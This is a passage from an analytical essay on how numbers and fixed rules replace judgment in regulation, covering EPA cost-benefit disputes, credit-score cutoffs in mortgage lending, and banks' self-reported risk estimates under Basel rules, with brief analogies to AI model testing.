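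The federal government still uses more than one discount rate. President Trump's Executive Order 14192 limits the total cost of new regulations, and OIRA discounts the costs and savings counted towards that limit at 7 per cent. A regulation that imposes $200 million a year from 2027 is entered in the account as $163 million. OIRA's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192* defends the rate on the grounds that a cost may come before or after the saving that offsets it, so discounting favours neither. That is a fair argument about costs and savings, but the account leaves out the benefits of regulation. For water projects, federal agencies use 3.25 per cent in fiscal year 2026, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Change in Discount Rate for Water Resources Planning* (2026). Our $100 million in 50 years is worth $20.2 million today at the water-project rate and $3.4 million at OIRA's.

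### The price of a ton of carbon

The social cost of carbon is an estimate, in dollars, of the harm from emitting one more metric ton of carbon dioxide. Because the harm lasts for centuries, the estimate is very sensitive to the discount rate. It also depends on whose losses the analyst counts.

| Administration | General discount rates | Value of a ton emitted in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2009–2017 | 3% and 7% | $26 in the 2010 estimate, $42 by 2016 |
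| Trump, 2017–2021 | 3% and 7% | About $1 to $7 |
| Biden, 2021–2025 | 3% and 7%, then 2% | $51, then $190 in the EPA's 2023 estimate |
| Trump, from 2025 | 3% and 7% | None in the EPA's recent analyses |

The Obama figures are in 2007 dollars and the Biden figures in 2020 dollars, so $42 and $51 are nearly the same amount.

Obama's officials calculated the social cost of carbon by discounting climate harm at 2.5, 3 and 5 per cent, leaving out the 7 per cent rate in Circular A-4. Trump's officials restored the 7 per cent rate and counted only harm inside the United States. The second change accounts for most of the drop in the estimate, since at 3 per cent it brings the value down to $6 or $7 a ton by itself. Biden's officials counted harm worldwide again, and the EPA later combined newer models of climate damage with a 2 per cent rate. Each administration made choices it could defend and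 arrived at a number that suited its policy.

In January 2025 Trump disbanded the group of agencies that had produced the estimates. In May OMB told agencies to stop putting a dollar value on greenhouse gas emissions except where a statute plainly required it. Outside those cases, cost-benefit totals now leave out the climate benefits of regulations that cut emissions and the climate damage from repeals that raise them.

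When the EPA repealed most of its carbon limits for power plants in September 2026, it reported savings of $160 billion at a 3 per cent discount rate, according to GAO's *Environmental Protection Agency*, a review of the repeal for Congress. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, which counts climate damage, estimates that the costs of repealing power plant standards could exceed the benefits by about $1.5 trillion. Hankins, Doniger and Levin (2026), in *The EPA Cooks the Books in Trying to Cook the Planet*, put the amount the EPA left out at $2.2 trillion, but they work for an environmental group that is suing the agency. The EPA's decision to count no climate damage matters much more than the difference between these two figures.

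Leaving out climate effects did not always make net benefits positive. According to the American Action Forum's *Trump to Repeal All GHG Regulations on Power Plants*, the EPA found that a related proposal had negative net benefits once it included costs across the whole economy.

### Arsenic and the width of an honest estimate

Comparing costs and benefits affected where the EPA set its limit for arsenic in drinking water. In January 2001, the agency cut the limit from 50 parts per billion to 10, although its engineers considered 3 parts per billion feasible. The law required the EPA to set the limit as low as was feasible unless the benefits didn't justify the costs, and the agency chose 10 because it didn't think the benefits of a stricter limit would justify the costs.

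The EPA's cost-benefit analysis did not settle whether 10 micrograms per litre was the right limit for arsenic in drinking water. The agency valued the cancers avoided at between $140 million and $198 million a year. Utilities would have to build treatment plants, and the yearly cost of these depends on the discount rate. At the official rate of 3 per cent, the cost was about $180 million, within the range of benefits. At the other official rate, 7 per cent, it was about $206 million, above that range.

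In *The Arithmetic of Arsenic* (2002), the law professor Cass Sunstein found that, with reasonable assumptions, the yearly benefits of the EPA's limit on arsenic in drinking water could be anywhere from nothing to $560 million. Much of the data came from Taiwanese villagers who had drunk far more arsenic than most Americans do, and nobody knew how quickly the risk fell at lower doses. Cancer also takes years to develop, but the EPA valued each death avoided at $6.1 million, as if it would otherwise have happened immediately. For a death 20 years away, discounting reduces that value to $3.4 million at 3 per cent and $1.6 million at 7 per cent.

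Sunstein still wanted agencies to do these analyses because they inform decisions, but he didn't think the analysis was enough to determine this limit. An official could have defended a stricter or a looser one without misusing the data.

The Bush administration suspended the new limit on arsenic in drinking water in March 2001. In September a panel of the National Academy of Sciences concluded that the cancer risk was higher than the EPA had estimated, and in October the EPA kept the limit at 10 parts per billion. The scientific review made a looser limit harder to defend, but public outcry probably influenced the decision as much.

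### Mercury and the side benefits

The case for the EPA's December 2011 regulation of mercury and other toxic metals from power plants depended less on uncertain science than on which benefits should be counted. The EPA expected the regulation to cost $9.6 billion a year. It could put a price on only one benefit of lower mercury, the higher future earnings of children whose families ate fish they caught in lakes and rivers, which it valued at $4 million to $6 million a year. But the equipment that removes toxic metals also removes fine particles, which kill many more people. Counting the deaths this would prevent brought the yearly benefits to between $37 billion and $90 billion.

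The costs are at least 1,600 times the benefits if the side benefits are left out, but the benefits are roughly four to nine times the costs if the side benefits are counted.

There are reasonable arguments for both accounts. The Clean Air Act deals with fine particles in a separate programme, so an agency that counts them here can use one legal power for a purpose assigned to another. On the other hand, a death avoided is worth the same whichever section of the law prevents it, and agencies count a regulation's side effects when they are costs. Under Circular A-4, agencies should count both side benefits and side costs.

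In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled in *Michigan v. EPA* that the agency should have considered cost before deciding that regulating power plants was "appropriate and necessary". The Court did not decide whether side benefits could count. The Obama EPA then considered cost and reaffirmed its decision in 2016, the Trump EPA reversed it in 2020 by giving the side benefits almost no weight, and the Biden EPA restored it in 2023. The emission limits stayed in force throughout. Most plants had installed the equipment to meet them by the time the Court ruled, so the reversals made little difference to their emissions.

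In 2024 the Biden EPA tightened some of the limits and required plants to monitor particles continuously. *Final Rule Rescinding 2024 MATS Rule and Reinstating 2012 Standards* (Hart-Curran, 2026) compares that decision with its repeal in February 2026. The EPA had estimated that from 2028 to 2037 the 2024 rule would cost $790 million and produce $260 million in health benefits and $130 million in climate benefits, for a net cost of $400 million. It adopted the rule anyway, because the law required it to take account of better technology and because it believed that the benefits it couldn't put a dollar value on were significant.

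The repeal saves the industry $670 million, according to EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Final Repeal of Amendments* (2026). The agency expects plants to emit 1,531 more pounds of mercury in 2035, a 23 per cent increase, but put no dollar value on this or any other harm. It then treated the whole saving as the net benefit.

If we count the earlier health and climate benefits as costs of the repeal, its gain falls to about $280 million. That comparison is rough, because the two analyses use dollars of different years and different assumptions about the industry. But the repeal would probably still have passed a cost-benefit test that included every effect the EPA knew how to price. By leaving out numbers that might not have changed the result, the agency made it harder to see that the repeal had a respectable case.

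Critics of the repeal also pointed to earlier regulations that had cost as much per unit of pollution removed. Hart-Curran reports that the EPA replied that it did not believe there was "any particular threshold" for whether a control was cost-effective. An agency that publishes cost figures still has discretion if it can decide afterwards what cost is too high.

### Clean air without a price

On 12 January 2026 the EPA published a final regulation for gas turbines. In the accompanying *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026), the agency said it would no longer put a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. An internal email extended the new language to all proposals from the agency's air office, according to The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026).

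The EPA described the change as narrow. It would continue to estimate emissions, and its administrator, Lee Zeldin, wrote that it would "still be considering lives saved", as ABC News (2026) reported. It also promised to resume calculating dollar values once its models met "rigorous" standards, according to Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026). But in the mercury repeal, the agency left out not only dollar values but also estimates of the illnesses and deaths from extra fine particles and ozone. Three major regulations it completed in the following months included only standard paragraphs about health, according to Resources' *Pending Deregulation of Greenhouse Gas Emissions Could Create Significant Negative Health Effects*.

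The EPA argued that its past estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision", especially where the air was already fairly clean. This is partly reasonable, because scientists are less sure about the effects of fine particles at very low concentrations, and a single figure in a press release conceals that. But the agency had long published ranges alongside its central estimates, as Resources for the Future points out in a reply, and had tested how the results changed under different assumptions. Expert panels had also repeatedly reviewed the methods. The reply comes from economists who helped build the field they are defending, so one might discount their confidence a little.

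Their comparison with the cost side is harder to dismiss. Costs are uncertain too, since companies often find cheaper ways to comply than predicted. The turbine analysis includes six lines on that uncertainty, with an acknowledgment that the costs may be overestimates, but it still lists them in dollars. Uncertainty therefore doesn't justify leaving out only the benefit figure.

### Can courts and critics catch a bad number?

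In *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation* (1995), the law professor Wendy Wagner argued that agencies exaggerate how much of a safety standard comes from science so that they don't have to answer for the policy choices in it. Some questions sound scientific, but no practical experiment can answer them. The physicist Alvin Weinberg had calculated that it would take about eight billion mice to detect the genetic effect of one very low dose of radiation. An agency that regulates such a dose has to choose an assumption about its effect. It has an incentive to present that choice as a scientific finding, because judges defer to scientific expertise and voters can't easily argue with it.

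Wagner's argument was about toxic standards, but it also fits the EPA's reasons for dropping health benefits. The agency made a choice about how to treat uncertainty and presented it as scientific caution, which it applied to the benefits but not to the costs.

The usual reply is that critics can check a published calculation. They did so in the three cases below, but exposure alone did not stop any of the decisions. GAO could challenge the Delaware study in detail because the Corps had written down its distances and growth rates. Officials claimed that ending limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles would save Americans $1.3 trillion. *EPA’s Misleading Claim of $1.3 Trillion in Deregulatory ‘Savings’* (McDonald, 2026) then showed that the figure left out every benefit of the limits, and that by one of the EPA's own calculations the repeal could cost billions. The EPA also claimed that repealing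 the mercury amendments would protect affordable electricity, but its analysis shows a change in retail prices of 0.0 per cent. Reilly (2026), in *EPA*, compared the two within days of the repeal.

Critics can challenge factual errors in a cost-benefit analysis more easily than the judgments behind it. They can use a chart to show that Australia is not 3,600 nautical miles from Philadelphia, but they can't prove in the same way that 3 per cent is the right discount rate. Similarly, an outsider with a company's AI test data would probably catch a mistake in addition, but would find it much harder to challenge the company's decision to stop testing after ten attempts.

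Courts can constrain regulators more than critics can, because they can cancel a regulation. In 2006 the agency that sets fuel economy standards gave no value to lower carbon emissions from light trucks, because it said estimates varied too widely. A federal appeals court rejected this in 2007, accepting that the range was wide but writing that the value was "certainly not zero". The Obama administration's estimates of the social cost of carbon followed from that dispute. OMB's 2025 instruction brought back the practice the court rejected, for much the same reason the agency gave in 2006.

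Judges have also used an agency's figures against stricter regulation. In 1991 another appeals court struck down most of the EPA's ban on asbestos. The court calculated from the agency's own estimates that parts of the ban would cost tens of millions of dollars for each life saved, and it criticised the EPA for counting benefits over only 13 years and then relying on unquantified later benefits. The EPA did not complete another ban until 2024, and it covered only one type of asbestos. In 2011 a court cancelled a financial regulation because the Securities and Exchange Commission had "inconsistently and opportunistically framed the costs and benefits". A demanding court can therefore protect the public from a bad analysis, but it can also shield an industry from a good regulation whose benefits are hard to count.

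Caroline Cecot and Kip Viscusi reviewed court decisions on agencies' cost-benefit analyses in *Judicial Review of Agency Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2015) and found that judges were often able to examine an agency's assumptions, although some did so much more closely than others. In *Deregulatory Cost-Benefit Analysis and Regulatory Stability* (2019), Cecot added that a good analysis makes a regulation harder to repeal. A new administration has to explain why its figures differ from the old ones, and companies may already have paid for the equipment needed to comply, so a repeal saves less. The mercury limits of 2011 survived for roughly these reasons. This protection comes from the difficulty of contradicting a public record, as the commitment argument for fixed numbers would predict.

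An agency that stops producing a figure gives a court much less to examine. Jeff Holmstead, who ran the EPA's air office under George W. Bush and is now at the law firm Bracewell, said in January 2026 that the agency must consider both costs and benefits, but that there is "no legally enforceable requirement" to do it in any particular way (Bracewell 2026). But the older figures are still public. The Supreme Court requires an agency that changes its policy to give a reasoned explanation for disregarding the facts behind the old one, and Hart-Curran expects that opponents of the mercury repeal may use this rule to challenge the missing health estimates.

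## Did credit scores take judgment out of lending?

Few regulations resemble one another, and nobody may ever learn whether the forecast behind one was right. Mortgage applications are much more alike, and lenders receive millions of them and learn within a few years who has repaid. Kaplow's comparison favours a rule under these conditions, so if a number can replace judgment anywhere, it should be able to do so in lending.

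### From the loan officer to the score

A credit score ranks people by how likely they are to fall behind on a loan, with higher scores for safer borrowers. Analysts build a score by using past borrowers' records to find which facts about them were associated with default, then assigning points to each fact. Fair, Isaac and Company began selling such systems to finance companies in the late 1950s. The first were printed cards on which a clerk added up an applicant's points, as Poon recounts in *From New Deal institutions to capital markets* (2009), a history of how scores reached the mortgage business.

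Without a score, a loan officer decided whether an applicant seemed creditworthy, which many people thought of as a matter of character. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 made it riskier for lenders to rely on such impressions. It banned discrimination by sex and marital status, and in 1976 Congress added race, religion, national origin and age. The regulation under the Act lets a scoring system consider an applicant's age if the system is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" and doesn't count old age against anyone. A lender who relies on judgment generally may not. A lender accused of prejudice could now point to a formula, the kind of protection Porter thought officials look for in numbers.

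The best-known score, FICO, dates from 1989 and runs from 300 to 850. The three national credit bureaus, which collect records of people's debts and payments, each calculate it with a formula from Fair Isaac. The formulas leave out income and occupation because those facts would cost the bureaus too much to collect and keep up to date. A mortgage lender who has an applicant's FICO score still has to find out whether the applicant can afford the house.

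Mortgage lenders adopted credit scores late, after Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac introduced them. Congress had created these two companies to buy mortgages from lenders, so that the lenders would have money for new ones. Until the mid-1990s, the companies controlled the quality of these loans with thick books of guidelines, which lenders interpreted differently. Mortgage brokers, who earned a commission on each loan, also put together the applicants' credit reports and could correct entries by hand. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept adding rules to close loopholes. A former Fair Isaac specialist told Poon that in the end nobody who followed the rules to the letter would ever have made a loan, and that brokers had even more reason to find ways around them. The detailed rules had increased discretion, as Reiss suspected.

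Freddie Mac wanted a measure of credit history that brokers couldn't alter. It chose the FICO score, a product for credit cards and small loans, though it could have bought the credit bureaus' raw records and fed them into its own formula. It never fully explained this choice, even to Fair Isaac, the company that created the score.

### The three levels of review

In July 1995 Freddie Mac sent lenders a letter about how to use the score. Bubb and Kaufman quote its instructions in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*.

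| FICO score | What the lender had to do |
|---|---|
| Above 660 | A basic review |
| 620 to 660 | A comprehensive review of the applicant's credit history |
| Below 620 | A particularly detailed review, and normally no loan unless there were extenuating circumstances |

Freddie Mac had found that borrowers with credit scores below 620 were 18 times as likely to enter foreclosure as those with scores above 660. Fannie Mae adopted the same cutoffs. Poon cites people in the industry who said it had little choice, because lenders were sending it the loans Freddie Mac had turned down.

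Lenders could approve borrowers who scored below 620 or 660. Fannie Mae told lenders in 1997 that it did not specify a lowest acceptable score, and it had none until 2008. Lenders used their discretion both above and below the cutoffs. Avery, Bostic and colleagues wrote in *Credit Risk, Credit Scoring, and the Performance of Home Mortgages* (1996) that whatever cutoff a lender chose, some people with bad scores would get loans and some with good scores would not, because of other facts about them. Lenders used the cutoffs to decide which applications to examine most closely, much as Koessler and colleagues would let an AI risk threshold trigger more tests.

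Both companies also built the cutoffs into software. A lender enters the house's value and the applicant's score, income and debts into Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter or Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector, and the program recommends approval or a closer look, but never rejection. By 2002 about two-thirds of home mortgages went through these programs or similar ones, according to Credit Slips' *Automated Underwriting* (2006).

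The program takes minutes, but a closer review can take a loan officer days, so lenders had a good reason to avoid applicants who needed one. Among loans from 2003 to 2007 that were too large for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy, Bubb and Kaufman counted 1,530 to borrowers with a score of 619 and 3,238 to borrowers with 620. A one-point difference in creditworthiness is too small to explain that gap. Lenders had come to treat advice about how carefully to review applicants as something close to a cutoff for lending, even in a part of the market where the two companies bought almost nothing.

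### Were scored decisions fairer?

Scoring reduced one kind of arbitrary decision. Under the old guidelines, lenders often rejected an applicant over a single serious problem, according to Credit Slips, whereas a program can weigh a missed payment against a large deposit.

Gates, Perry and Zorn (2002) found that Freddie Mac's software predicted default better and discriminated less than traditional processing, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Study Finds Freddie Mac's Automated Underwriting Less Biased Against Minority, Low-Income Applicants*. Gates and Zorn had an interest in the result, since they worked for Freddie Mac and the newsletter thought their study might affect new class actions against both companies. The result is still plausible. A lender who can predict default more accurately can approve more people without losing more money, and many of them will be applicants a cautious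 loan officer would have refused.

The Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) compared three credit scores, including one built by the Board's own economists, with people's later repayment. It found that the scores predicted repayment well and were not biased against any demographic group. It also found that Black and Hispanic people had lower scores on average than non-Hispanic white people.

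Those findings are compatible, and together they show that a lender using scores still has to judge where to set the cutoff. Suppose 80 per cent of white applicants and 55 per cent of Black applicants have a score of at least 620. If the lender lowers its cutoff from 620 to 580, the figures become 88 and 70 per cent, and the gap shrinks from 25 points to 18. The formula hasn't changed, and no loan officer has treated anyone differently because of their race. But the lender will have more defaults, and credit records can't determine how many more are worth accepting for the smaller gap, so someone has to decide. An accurate score can also perpetuate a past injustice, since a person whom a broker steered into an expensive loan is more likely to have missed payments on it.

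### Why defaults jump at 620

People with scores of 619 and 620 are almost identical, so economists can treat the cutoff as an experiment. Keys, Mukherjee, Seru and Vig (2010) studied mortgages that lenders had sold to investors, mainly those for which borrowers had given little proof of their income or assets. Loans just above 620 defaulted more often than loans just below it. Keys and colleagues argued that this happened because investors preferred loans with scores of at least 620. A lender could count on selling such a loan and would not bear the loss if it defaulted, so it checked the borrower less carefully than one with a score of 619, whose loan it might have to keep.

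Bubb and Kaufman accept that defaults jump at 620 but explain the jump differently. They argue that lenders checked less carefully from 620 upwards because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had told them they could, and that this was sensible. A check costs about the same for every applicant but prevents fewer losses among safer ones. In a simplified version of their model, a check costs a share *c* of the loan and catches a share *s* of the people who would default, and those who default repay nothing. The check is worth making if the applicant's chance of default, *p*, is high enough:

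*p > c / s*

If a check on a $100,000 loan costs $2,000 and catches half of the future defaulters, the lender should check only applicants whose chance of default is above 4 per cent. About 4 per cent of borrowers just below that line will default, compared with only about 2 per cent of those just above it, because the check has screened out half of the future defaulters. The borrowers who looked riskier therefore default less often, even if the lender sells none of its loans.

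The main data that Keys and colleagues used contained only loans that lenders had sold, so it couldn't show whether the chance of a sale rose at 620. Bubb and Kaufman used records that also covered loans the lenders had kept. These are their results for loans from 2003 to 2007 within the size limits for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac:

| | At 620 | At 660 |
|---|---|---|
| Default rate below the cutoff | 23.2% | 15.3% |
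| Change in default rate at the cutoff | +3.3 points | +2.1 points |
| Change in share of loans sold | −0.6 points | −0.2 points |

Lenders were no more likely to sell a loan if the borrower's credit score was 620 than if it was 619, so the prospect of a sale can't explain why they took less care with borrowers at 620.

Keys and colleagues replied that Bubb and Kaufman had mixed two markets, and that only private investors, not Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, had cared about a score of 620. But 18 per cent of the loans belonged to both kinds of owner at different times, and lenders still used the cutoff in 2008 and 2009, when private investors had stopped buying. Keys and colleagues had also argued that laws against predatory lending in Georgia and New Jersey made loans harder to sell and changed the pattern at 620, but Bubb and Kaufman found that the laws had no effect on the share of loans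 sold. The 2009 version of *Securitization and Moral Hazard* (Bubb and Kaufman 2009) reported that lenders who seldom sold their loans used the cutoff at least as much as lenders who often did.

Bubb and Kaufman have the better explanation of the cutoff. Selling loans may still have made lenders careless in general, but the jump at 620 doesn't prove it. Under either explanation, lenders examined people with a score of 619 more closely, and their lower default rate suggests that this worked. Loan officers were learning things the score didn't capture, and above the cutoff lenders gave up that information because it cost too much to collect.

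In Bubb and Kaufman's data, the share of loans with little or no proof of income jumps at credit scores of 620 and 660. That is a problem for Keys and colleagues, who selected loans with little documentation and so partly selected them by how carefully the lender had checked. Lenders still considered a borrower's income, but on many of these loans nobody had fully verified it, so a file could contain an accurate score and an invented salary. The jump shows that lying about income became easier for borrowers whose scores were one point higher, though it doesn't show how many borrowers or brokers lied.

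### Lending by the score alone

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac mainly used the score to screen out risky borrowers. Other lenders realised they could use the same scale to price loans to those borrowers. Poon calls this a change from control by screening to control by risk. The rating agency Standard & Poor's encouraged the change by testing lenders' software against FICO scores. In 1998 about half of ordinary mortgages and 30 per cent of riskier ones had a credit score in their data files, and by 2003 virtually all did. In the first quarter of 2003, private companies issued $37 billion of securities backed by subprime mortgages, the riskiest kind. In the first quarter of 2006 they issued $114 billion.

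Poon argues that the shared score made this market possible. House prices were also rising and investors had plenty of money, so it is hard to say how much the score contributed. But lenders would have struggled to sell so many risky loans to strangers without a common measure of the risk.

Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) studied subprime mortgages that lenders had made and sold between 1997 and 2006. A borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house explained 3 per cent of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50 per cent in 2006. Lenders had come to rely on facts they could pass on to investors as numbers, and had less reason to collect what a loan officer might learn from an interview. They argue that this shift helps explain why models based on the earlier loans predicted too few defaults among the later ones.

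Suppose a lender in 1997 interviews everyone with a score of 620, approves only those with secure jobs, and 10 per cent of these borrowers default. A model fitted to its records will predict a 10 per cent default rate at 620. If the lender then drops the interviews, it will also approve people with insecure jobs, and the default rate might rise to 15 per cent. The formula and the applicants haven't changed, but the model's prediction depended on interviews that don't appear in its data. In November 2007 Standard & Poor's raised its forecast of defaults on loans without documentation by about 60 per cent.

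Bubb and Kaufman list an earlier version of this study among the papers that rely on Keys and colleagues' interpretation of the 620 cutoff, but the change in how lenders set interest rates doesn't depend on that interpretation.

An AI test could mislead a developer in the same way. The low-scoring models it released in the past may have been harmless partly because engineers who knew the models well held back the doubtful ones. If the company later releases every model that scores below the cutoff, the test will protect people less well than its record suggests.

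### Who chose the new rules?

Fannie Mae introduced a minimum credit score in 2008, which later stood at 620. The company dropped it for new applications in its software from 16 November 2025. Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes DU Version 12.0 November Update* (2025) describe the replacement as "a minimum credit risk standard", which depends on the software's evaluation of the borrower's credit.

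Loan officers gained no discretion when Fannie Mae dropped its minimum credit score of 620, because the software still makes the recommendation. Borrowers can no longer check their scores against a published minimum. Fannie Mae lists the factors that its software considers, but the release notes give no figure to replace 620. The people who design and adjust the software now make a choice that used to be public.

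The stated aim of dropping the 620 minimum was to widen access to mortgages, particularly for people with short credit histories, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Fannie Mae Ending Its Hard 620 Score Cutoff*. Bill Pulte directs the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and took control of both in 2008. He called the change a "big deal for consumers" but a "small or nothing deal for underwriting", according to Mortgage Professional's *Fannie Mae scraps minimum credit score for DU loans*. These claims seem hard to reconcile unless the main effect is that people with scores below 620 stop assuming they will be refused. Pulte may be right about underwriting, since Fannie Mae's software had made its own assessment of credit records since 2000 and the minimum was an extra test.

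Fannie Mae relaxed another check at the same time. Under its *Selling Guide Announcement (SEL-2025-09)* (2025), if a loan qualifies, Fannie Mae no longer penalizes the lender when the borrower turns out to have had undisclosed debts other than mortgages. Lenders must still look for such debts.

The FHFA also decides which scores lenders may use. A 2018 law required it to set up a process for approving other scoring models (Orrick, *Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, and FHA announce new credit score models*, 2026). In April 2026, the agency and the federal housing department announced that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would accept VantageScore 4.0, which the three credit bureaus own, and later a newer FICO score called 10T. In FHFA's *Homebuying Advances into New Era of Credit Score Competition*, officials described the new models as predictive but spoke mostly of lower costs, competition and access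 to home ownership, and they credited President Trump.

The first stage covered only 21 lenders, according to MBA Newslink's *FHFA, HUD Announce Next Steps for VantageScore 4.0, FICO 10T Adoption*. In July Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac published more data for comparing the new scores with the old one (Nunes, 2026, *GSEs Release Historical FICO 10T Data, Expand VantageScore 4.0 file*). By early September Pulte had opened VantageScore to every lender that sells to the two companies (Once, 2026, *FHFA opens VantageScore 4.0 to all GSE lenders immediately*). Around the same time he called the bureaus "cartel-like" and told them to cut their prices (Sinnock, 2026, *Pulte*), although they own the score he was promoting. In September 37 per cent of applications in Fannie Mae's software included a VantageScore (Bolivar, 2026, *Pulte targets FICO ‘monopolies’ while lenders shift to VantageScore*).

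Cheaper scores and wider access are reasonable aims, but a political appointee weighed them, and his decision can change an applicant's score even when the applicant hasn't changed. Sinnock (2026) reports in *GSEs, Rocket give lenders new reasons to adopt VantageScore* that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have also unified their pricing for the two scores. A lender that can choose between them has a reason to prefer the one that tends to be higher.

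Pulte has also considered letting lenders use reports from two bureaus instead of three. Analysts at Bank of America Securities found that this would raise scores under either model, as Finkelstein (2026) reported in *Pennymac adopts VantageScore as bi-merge debate heats up*. Suppose the three bureaus give someone scores of 600, 630 and 650. Lenders usually use the middle score, 630. A lender that could leave out the lowest report and average the other two would get 640 from the same formula and payment record.

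## What happens when a company computes its own risk score?

Large banks estimate how risky their own loans are, and those estimates determine how much capital regulators require them to hold. The Army Corps of Engineers also scored its own projects, but banks had to get their scoring methods approved in advance. Their record is therefore a better test of whether supervision can keep organizations honest when they score themselves.

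### From a bank's estimate to its capital

A bank's capital is the money its shareholders have put in or left in the business. It absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Regulators require a minimum ratio:

*capital ratio = capital / risk-weighted assets*

To find its risk-weighted assets, a bank multiplies each loan by a percentage called a risk weight and adds up the results. Suppose a bank has $7 of capital and $200 of loans, and the minimum ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets is 8 per cent. If the risk weights average 50 per cent, the bank has $100 of risk-weighted assets and a ratio of 7 per cent, which is below the minimum. If they average 40 per cent, it has $80 of risk-weighted assets and a ratio of 8.75 per cent, so it meets the minimum with the same capital and borrowers.

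Regulators from the major economies agree on these rules in the Basel Committee. In their first agreement, in 1988, they set the weights themselves, and a loan to a risky company usually required as much capital as a loan to a safe one. Since risky companies pay more interest, banks had a reason to prefer lending to them. The second agreement, Basel II, let large banks estimate the risk of each loan with their own models.

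The most important estimate is the chance that the borrower will default within a year. At 0.38 per cent, the median in German data, the Basel formula gives a risk weight of 65 per cent, and the bank needs $5.19 of capital for every $100 it lends without collateral. If the bank estimated 0.54 per cent instead, it would need $6.09.

In Germany, supervisors examined a bank's risk model before approving it, and the bank had to show that it had already used the model internally for at least three years. The bank then had to compare its estimates with actual defaults every year and correct the model if they differed.

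### What German banks reported

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied what happened after Germany introduced Basel II in 2007. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in their data adopted the new approach, but these made about half of the loans. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time. For several years, therefore, the same bank was estimating the chance of default on all its corporate loans, while only some of the estimates affected its capital. These are the averages for 2008 to 2012:

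| | Estimate affects capital | Estimate doesn't affect capital yet |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Because the two groups of loans might have gone to different kinds of companies, Behn and colleagues compared loans to the same company in the same year. They found that banks' estimates of the company's chance of default were 22 to 29 per cent lower where the estimates affected capital. Banks should roughly agree on this chance, because a company that defaults on one loan generally counts as defaulting on all of them.

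Banks understated risk most where doing so saved the most capital. Under the Basel formula, a small cut in estimated risk lowers the capital requirement most for safe borrowers. Among the quarter of loans that banks rated safest, the average estimated default rate was 0.06 per cent, but 0.53 per cent defaulted. Banks with little spare capital also gave lower estimates than better-capitalised banks did for the same company. Behn and colleagues calculate that if the formula had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76 per cent more, for the part of these loans without collateral.

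The estimates that affected capital were still too low in 2012, after the German economy had recovered, so the recession at the start of this period probably doesn't fully explain the error. A model built on data from good years will predict too few defaults in a recession, but the same banks' other estimates were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards.

Behn and colleagues found that banks understated risk mostly in new loans, though they do not accuse the banks of fraud. The estimate for an existing loan did not fall when supervisors approved the model for its portfolio. Banks understated risk by more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it. The difference was about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010. Supervisors had approved the formulas, but some inputs, such as the quality of a company's management, were matters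 of opinion. A loan officer who left out bad news about a new borrower reduced the capital the bank had to hold, and nobody had an earlier estimate to compare with the new one.

Competition between banks could also make the risk estimates too low, even if nobody has shaded them. When several banks compete for a borrower, the bank whose model estimates the lowest risk may offer the best terms and win the loan. Its estimates will then be too low on the loans it makes. Behn and colleagues can't rule this out, but they think the interest rates are evidence against it, because banks charged more on the loans they had reported as safer. The interest-rate data cover only a small part of the sample, since the researchers had to work out the rates from companies' accounts.

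Supervisors didn't collect interest rates, so they couldn't make this comparison. They also examined hundreds of models one at a time, and a single portfolio may contain too few defaults to prove that a model is biased. Behn and colleagues had nearly 300,000 loan records. They say their results are equally consistent with supervisors having been captured by the banks and with supervisors having been naive.

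### Several banks, one loan

American regulators could check banks' risk estimates without waiting for borrowers to default. Several banks often share a large loan, and from 2009 the biggest banks had to report their own risk estimates for the loans they shared. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared fifteen banks' estimates with the median estimate for the same loan at the same time. One bank's estimates were on average 25 per cent below the median, and another's were 69 per cent above it.

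Banks with less capital gave lower estimates of the chance of default. Across a portfolio, the difference could reach a percentage point, enough to raise the capital ratio on a typical set of loans by as much as a third, for example from 9 to 12 per cent. The pattern was weaker for publicly traded companies, about which outsiders know more.

Plosser and Santos found that the pattern persisted when they compared each bank with itself over time, so a lasting tendency among low-capital banks to be bolder and honestly see less risk can't explain it. These banks' estimates also did less to explain the interest rates they charged, so their loan officers were probably using information left out of the reports.

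This evidence is weaker than the German evidence in one respect, because Plosser and Santos measured disagreement between banks, and the median bank could also be wrong. Some of the fifteen banks were also still in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet affect their official capital. Those banks did not yet gain directly from low estimates, but they had a reason to get supervisors used to them.

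Plosser and Santos concluded that regulators needed some way to make banks report honestly. Regulators can penalize banks for bad models, but Sizova (2022), in *Banks’ Next Top Model*, collected data on how banks revised their models and found that the penalties were too weak to deter misreporting.

### The output floor

In 2017 the Basel Committee limited how much a bank can gain from its own models. Under the output floor, a bank's risk-weighted assets can't be lower than 72.5 per cent of what they would be under the regulators' standard weights.

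If the standard weights average 65 per cent, the earlier bank, with $7 of capital and $200 of loans, has $130 of risk-weighted assets under them, so its floor is $94.25. The bank's own models give $80, but it has to use the higher figure. Its ratio is therefore 7.4 per cent instead of 8.75, and it now fails the capital requirement. The bank keeps some discretion because it can still use its models to reduce the total from $130 to $94.25, but more optimistic estimates would not lower it further.

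The Committee also set stricter minimums for the estimates. In 2017, the European Central Bank began a review of banks' models that involved more than 200 on-site examinations.

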